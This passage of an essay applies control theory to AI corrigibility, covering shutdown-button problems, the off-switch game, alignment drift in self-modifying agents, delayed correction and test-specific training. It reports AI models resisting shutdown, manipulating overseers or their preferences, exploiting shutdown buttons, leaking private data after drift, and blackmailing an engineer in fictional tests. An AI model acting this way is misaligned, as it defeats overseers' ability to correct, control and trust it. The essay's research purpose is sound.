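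The loss from a change is at least bounded if the dial's range and the planner's horizon are limited, so a designer could set the penalty for interfering with the dial above that bound. But Soares points out that, despite such a penalty, an agent with a strong incentive to manipulate people will look for actions that have the same effect but do not count as manipulation.

### Making maximisers correctable

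In tests, some current language models have resisted being shut down. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates the five conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not stop people from pressing the button.
3. It does not try to get the button pressed.
4. Any agents that it creates also respect shutdown commands.
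5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Most goals conflict with these conditions, just as the planning thermostat's goal gives it a reason to jam its dial. One remedy is to compensate the agent for its loss. The planning thermostat would receive 16 points per step whenever someone turned its dial from 20 to 16. Less compensation would leave it some reason to resist, and more would give it a reason to provoke people into turning the dial. A related method makes the agent plan as if the chance of shutdown were fixed whatever it did. Soares objects that the agent could exploit the shutdown button. For example, it could buy a lottery ticket and arrange for someone to press the button if the ticket lost. The ticket would then have won in every case where nobody pressed the button.

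The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced, relies on the agent's uncertainty about what people want. A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. If the person knows best, waiting is valuable. This carries over to a planning controller that is unsure of its reference. Suppose that a thermostat thinks the right temperature is 20 with probability 0.75 and 16 with probability 0.25. On its own, the best it can do is hold the room at 19, with an expected squared error of

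0.75 × 1² + 0.25 × 3² = 3

If the thermostat lets a well-informed person set the dial, the error is zero. If the person chooses the wrong setting one time in five, always obeying the dial has an expected error of 0.2 × 16, or 3.2. The thermostat would then do better to ignore the dial, and better still to treat the setting as evidence about the right one. Deference therefore disappears once the agent is confident enough in its own judgement. The agent may also be uncertain about the wrong things. Soares imagines an agent that is unsure whether opiates or stimulants make people happiest. When people resist the opiates, it switches to stimulants but still opposes anyone who tries to turn it off.

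Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's work on safe interruptibility concerns agents that learn by trial and error. If interruptions reduce an agent's reward, it may learn to avoid them, so they propose making it learn as if interruptions would not recur. Control engineers do something similar when an industrial controller's heater is disconnected. They freeze the controller's running sum of its error, which would otherwise keep accumulating and cause an overshoot when the heater is reconnected. In Powers' theory, the equivalent would be to suspend reorganisation during an interruption. This approach protects against learned avoidance but not against a planner that foresees the interruption.

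Exact compensation is so hard to achieve that Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote the proposal to pay AIs, would train agents to have no preference between lives of different lengths, even if one gets slightly better. People can have such gaps in their preferences. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still do so after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, although they always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley's agents compare outcomes only within each length of life and ignore how their actions change the chances of each length. He and his colleagues trained simple agents this way by reducing the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length.

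A planning controller needs something like this because a plain sum of errors can fail in either direction. Suppose a thermostat has a predicted squared error of 1 per step while it runs, and someone may press a button that switches it off after 10 steps instead of 100. If it counts errors only while it runs, an early shutdown reduces the total from 100 to 10, so minimizing the total favors causing a shutdown. If it also counts the cold room afterwards, at 100 per step, the shutdown adds 9,000, so minimizing the total favors preventing it. A neutral planner gives each running time a fixed weight, say one half. Leaving the button alone then scores (10 + 100)/2, or 55, while blocking it, which adds 5 to the total, scores 60. Lower is better, so the planner leaves the button alone.

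A controller that is neutral about how long it runs may still resist having its goal changed. A hundred steps with a thermostat's dial at 20 and a hundred steps with it at 16 are runs of the same length, so the thermostat may still prefer the first and resist having its dial changed. The overseer would have to shut it down and then restart it with a new goal.

Nayebi replaces the single reward with five scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing the task. They are weighted so that a lower-priority score cannot outweigh a higher-priority one. For example, with weights of 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1 and a task score between −10 and 10, acting without waiting for permission loses 200 points on deference and can gain at most 190 on truthfulness, side effects and the task combined. Nayebi proves that, with such weights, the best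 policy in a one-round off-switch game is to wait for the person, tell the truth and leave the switch alone. If the agent has to learn the scores, the guarantee weakens in proportion to its learning errors.

Nayebi also proves that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every world that contains an off switch, a way to tamper with the reward, and some harmful states that earn a positive reward. The last assumption limits the result because it means the reward was already wrong.

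A controller could use the same ordering if its loops took turns by priority, with the task loop acting only when the loops above it had no error. This would avoid the wasteful compromises of ordinary conflict between loops. The designer would still have to choose each loop's perceptual function carefully, including the one for truthfulness, because a loop that only kept the off switch working would oppose an engineer who came to remove the switch.

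In *0. CAST*, Harms (2024) proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal. He argues that it is almost the only useful goal that an AI would not protect from change, so a nearly corrigible AI might help its makers correct its remaining faults. He later said that his attempt to formalise the idea had "failed catastrophically", and in November 2025 he published a list of flaws, including the claim about nearly corrigible AIs. He also warns that a corrigible AI would be highly vulnerable to misuse, since it would serve whoever was in charge of it.

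This proposal translates easily into Powers' terms. The top loop would control the gap between what the overseer wants and what the AI is doing:

error = w − p

where w is the temperature that the overseer wants and p is the room's temperature. If the overseer changes her mind from 20 to 16, the AI has an error until it cools the room, so it works to carry out the change. But it can also remove the error by persuading her to want 20 again. One reader of Harms' proposal imagined images that could alter a person's preferences, and argued that the AI must be able to tell manipulation from a legitimate change of mind. Harms agreed that this was the murkiest part of the plan. The error signal cannot settle it, because it falls to zero in either case.

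## Correction as a feedback loop run by people

People who correct an AI are controllers too, because they compare its behaviour with what they want and act on the difference. Their feedback loop therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses as any other.

### A perfect start or repeated correction

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, describes two ways to send a driverless car from San Francisco to Los Angeles. One is to calculate every movement of the steering wheel and pedals in advance and have the car carry them out without sensors. This would work if someone could predict the weather, the friction of every stretch of road and the movements of every other car. In practice, small errors would build up until the car crashed. The other way is to give the car sensors and let it correct its course. For some tasks of this kind, engineers can prove that a feedback controller will reach its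 goal safely even if an adversary interferes with limited strength, whereas an adversary can usually find some disturbance that ruins a plan fixed in advance.

Shah applies this to the idea of giving an AI a complete utility function at the outset. The function would have to rank outcomes in circumstances nobody has imagined, after new technologies have changed what people want. With feedback, the AI can instead receive new information about what people want as circumstances change. Shah thinks any plan for aligning an AI needs some way to take in this information, but he does not think people must adjust the AI every few moments.

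In *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, Beren Millidge (2025) makes a similar argument about AIs that keep learning after their release or that improve themselves (recursive self-improvement, or RSI). Millidge imagines engineers who try to reach Mars by launching a rocket at exactly the right angle and never steering it. Turbulence during the launch shifts the angle slightly, so the rocket misses by millions of kilometres, and their physicists conclude that nobody can ever reach another planet. Millidge thinks pessimists about AI make the same mistake when they assume that designers must load exactly the right values before self-improvement begins.

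Suppose that an AI's behaviour is a distance x from what its overseers want. Each round of learning increases the distance by a tenth and adds a new fault of size 1:

next x = 1.1x + 1

An AI that starts perfectly, with x at zero, is at 3.3 after three rounds and at about 1,164 after fifty. Now suppose that in each round the overseers also remove half of the distance they measured at the start of it:

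next x = 0.6x + 1

An AI that starts 10 units from its target moves to 7, then 5.2, then 4.1, and eventually settles at 2.5. An AI that starts exactly on target also ends up 2.5 units away. Correction keeps the gap small but never closes it, and the starting point doesn't affect its final size. If the overseers removed less than a tenth of the gap each time, the gap would still grow without limit.

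Millidge accepts that some starting points are too bad to correct, like a rocket pointing at the ground. He also expects fairly simple systems to be able to steer much more complex ones, as a thermostat controls a room's temperature without modelling its air currents. The comparison is only partly reassuring because an AI, unlike air, might resist control. Millidge's plan starts with an AI that is already well aligned and willing to accept correction.

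### Evidence of drift

Some AI agents already change through use. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied personal assistants that rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools after feedback on a task. The updating agents completed more of the later tasks in all but one comparison, but they also had safety failures that paired agents without the updates avoided. For example, an agent might adopt a habit that was useful in one task and later disclose private information because of it. *SEABench* searched for task sequences that would produce such failures, so its results show that ordinary feedback can cause drift, but not how often it does.

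How fast agents drift determines how often people have to check them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tracked models that trained on data they had generated themselves and measured their safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually with each step. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports a faster decline in agents that learned that breaking rules earned them higher rewards. A monthly check might catch a gradual decline early but miss a rapid one until it was over.

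### What the loop needs

To correct a drifting AI, overseers need:

- a reference, meaning some idea of how the AI should behave
- a sensor, such as a set of tests, that detects the gap between this and what the AI does
- enough influence to close the gap
- corrections that work faster than the AI drifts.

Chin and colleagues derive similar conditions from a definition of control that is broader than power over a machine. They define being in control as being able to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals would not be achieved anyway. Nobody is in control of the sunrise, because the sun would rise anyway. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. If a court receives too much fake evidence made with AI, it may no longer be able to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI is running it.

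Their condition for having enough influence is requisite variety, an idea from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a range of responses that matches the range of disturbances it faces. If an AI can go wrong in six ways that each need a different remedy, overseers with two remedies can fix at most two. Variety also includes the strength and timing of responses. A heater may be too weak for a blizzard, and a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year can't respond in time. In 2014 the Swiss air force flew only during office hours, so the country had to call on France and Italy when an incident happened outside those hours.

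Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A room with a powerful heater may still freeze if someone has set the heater to stay below full power to save fuel. Similarly, a company may be able to withdraw a faulty AI but refuse to because its customers depend on it. The company's engineers then have less influence than you would expect from what they can technically do.

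Restricting an AI makes its overseers' job easier because the AI has fewer ways to go wrong, but it also makes the AI less able to deal with the unexpected. Similarly, a delivery company that dictates every turn its drivers take has less to fear from their private goals, but the drivers can no longer find a way round a closed road.

### Corrections that arrive late

A correction that works well when it is prompt can make things worse when it is late. Suppose developers want an assistant to refuse 40 of 100 test requests, and it refuses 50. Let x be the number of refusals above the target. In each round, the developers retrain the assistant to remove 80 per cent of the excess in their latest results. If the results are current, then

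xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.8xₜ

If the results are two rounds old, then

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.8xₜ₋₂

The table shows the excess in each round. The developers make no changes until their first results arrive.

| Round | Current results | One round old | Two rounds old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −6 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | −7.6 | −6 |
| 5 | 0 | −2.8 | −14 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.3 | −15.6 |
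| 8 | 0 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0 | −3.8 | 21.5 |

With current results, the problem is almost gone after two rounds. With results one round old, the assistant swings between too many refusals and too few, though the swings slowly shrink. With results two rounds old, the swings grow. By round 3 of that case, the excess is only 2, but the developers see a result of 10, so they remove another 8.

Developers who know their results are late can make smaller corrections. If they remove 30 per cent instead of 80, the excess in the last column falls to 1 by round 5, dips to −2.6 and then settles at zero. But smaller corrections are less effective against drift. If each round of learning adds 2 refusals, the excess settles at 2/0.8, or 2.5, with 80 per cent corrections made without delay, and at 2/0.3, or 6.7, with 30 per cent corrections.

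Millidge proposes pausing the AI after each round of self-improvement until people have tested and corrected it. If pausing is impossible, he thinks people could still take part in the loop as long as each round lasts weeks or months, which he considers likely if it involves retraining a model. That timescale is plausible for new models, but the assistants that Das and colleagues studied can rewrite their instructions after a single task. Unless someone pauses such an assistant too, it could go through many rounds before its next test.

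### A vague target and an unreliable sensor

One reader of Millidge's essay objected that alignment lacks both a clear target and a reliable way to measure how far a model is from it. If developers had both, the reader argued, they would not need control theory, because they could adjust the model's weights until the gap disappeared.

This last claim goes too far. Adjusting weights step by step to reduce a measured gap is a feedback loop, and a perfect measurement would not stop a model from drifting later or make a late correction arrive on time. The vague target is also a less serious problem than it sounds. Developers who disagree about what good character is can still agree that an assistant should not blackmail anyone, and keeping an AI within limits like that one does not require a precise target.

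The objection about measurement is much stronger. If the developers' tests miss five of the assistant's unwanted refusals, correcting it promptly will bring the measured excess to zero but leave a true excess of five. More forceful correction will only produce the same error sooner. But this doesn't favor a goal fixed in advance, because designers would need equally good tests to know that they had specified it correctly.

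Other readers questioned whether AIs drift smoothly enough to correct. A small change to a self-improving system might change its behaviour suddenly and greatly. Millidge thinks a rough understanding is enough, as long as adjustments move the system in the intended direction. Another reader said Millidge had misunderstood the pessimists, who fear that the first AI will already have the wrong goals and will accept correction only until it is capable enough to resist. In that case, repeated correction helps only if it changes those goals before the AI can resist.

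*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues for a more mathematical approach to alignment. Perrier thinks that too much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise, and that researchers seldom study how their methods interact. The proposed "Alignment Control Stack" divides the places where people can intervene into ten layers, from computer hardware through training and behaviour to government policy. Researchers would then use formal control theory to describe how a correction in one layer affects the others.

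In Perrier's simplest example, developers adjust a model's weights w during training and measure one feature of its behaviour, such as a toxicity score y:

y = c·w + noise

Each number in c is the effect of one weight on the score. The objective is to minimise the expected sum, over time, of

(y − y*)² + a penalty for large weights + a penalty for large adjustments

where y* is the target score. Under these assumptions, a standard method estimates the weights from the noisy scores and calculates the best adjustment. The controller that Perrier derives has no term for y*, however, so it steers the weights towards zero whatever the target is. This is easy to repair in the example, because anyone who knows c can work out which weights would produce the target score. Nobody has such a formula for honesty, so the example assumes away the difficulty that Millidge's critic raised.

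Perrier replies to such doubts that control theory includes methods for systems that engineers understand poorly, and that any optimisation method can exploit a flawed measure. Both points are fair, but methods that guarantee good performance despite uncertainty generally need a limit on how wrong the engineers' model of the system can be. Researchers can set such a limit for a rocket's thrust, but they do not know how to set one for an AI that redesigns itself. The layers may be useful sooner than the guarantees, because using them at least requires people to specify what a correction acts on.

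### Passing the test

Overseers control only what they perceive, and an experiment at Anthropic shows how easily a model can improve on a test without improving as much elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, put Claude models in fictional situations where they could pursue a goal by unethical means, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 similar situations in which an assistant declined to misbehave, but this reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. Training on answers that also gave ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such answers reduced it to about 1 per cent.

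This was a great success as measured by the test, but training on cases like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Suppose an AI misbehaves in 20 per cent of difficult situations, and one in a hundred of those situations resembles the test. If training reduces the rate to 1 per cent only in situations like the test, the test score falls from 20 to 1, but the overall rate falls only from 20 to 19.8 per cent. This resembles the lamp beside the thermostat's sensor, although nobody has tampered with anything.

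The researchers got better results from a different correction, training the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. These conversations were quite unlike the test, in which the AI itself faces the dilemma. The model improved as much on the test as it had with 28 times as much data of the other kind, and it also did better on the audits.

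The audits served as a separate check, like a second thermometer in another part of the room. They remain useful only while they are independent of the correction. If developers repeatedly choose whichever training method gives the best audit results, the audits become part of the feedback loop, and the developers need new ones to check whether the improvement extends beyond the original audits. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests and audits cover a limited range of failures.

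### When the target moves

An AI can also change what its overseers want. Shah points out that a driver knows the destination, whereas people do not fully know what they want from AI and have to find out along the way. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that interaction partly forms the preferences it is supposed to reveal. For example, people are more likely to choose a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing what appeared in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed in their posts.

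Kanwal and Tran therefore treat a person's preferences as part of the system that an AI's actions affect, along with the person's beliefs and the outside world. In a feedback loop, the gap between the AI's behaviour and the person's target can then close from either side. Suppose the assistant again refuses 50 requests and its overseers want it to refuse 40. Each round of retraining moves the assistant 30 per cent of the way towards their target, while getting used to the assistant moves their target 10 per cent of the way towards its behaviour. After one round, the assistant refuses 47 requests and the target is 41. The two eventually meet at 42.5, where the overseers see no error.

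This may not be a failure, since the overseers could have learned that some requests were more dangerous than they had thought. Chin and colleagues consider the ability to change goals essential to control, but they warn against changes that undermine more important goals. Their example is researchers who gradually shift from trying to publish good work to trying to publish as many papers as possible. That standard helps when the more important goal stays the same, but people's deeper values can change too.

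Kanwal and Tran do not think AI can avoid influencing people, so they propose limits on how it does so. For example, an AI should not set someone's momentary wants against their long-term values, and the person should still approve of what happened when they look back on it. This approval is a weak test by itself because the AI may have shaped the preferences by which the person judges, and a thoroughly manipulated person would approve. A separate limit on manipulation is therefore needed, and it requires a way to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion.

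Kanwal and Tran also discuss a stricter rule from Carroll and colleagues, which allows an AI to act only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences under consideration. They object that this rule would often prevent the AI from acting. As a more modest precaution, overseers could write down their original target and their reasons for it. They would then notice that their target had moved from 40 to 42.5, and could ask whether they had learned something or only grown used to the assistant.
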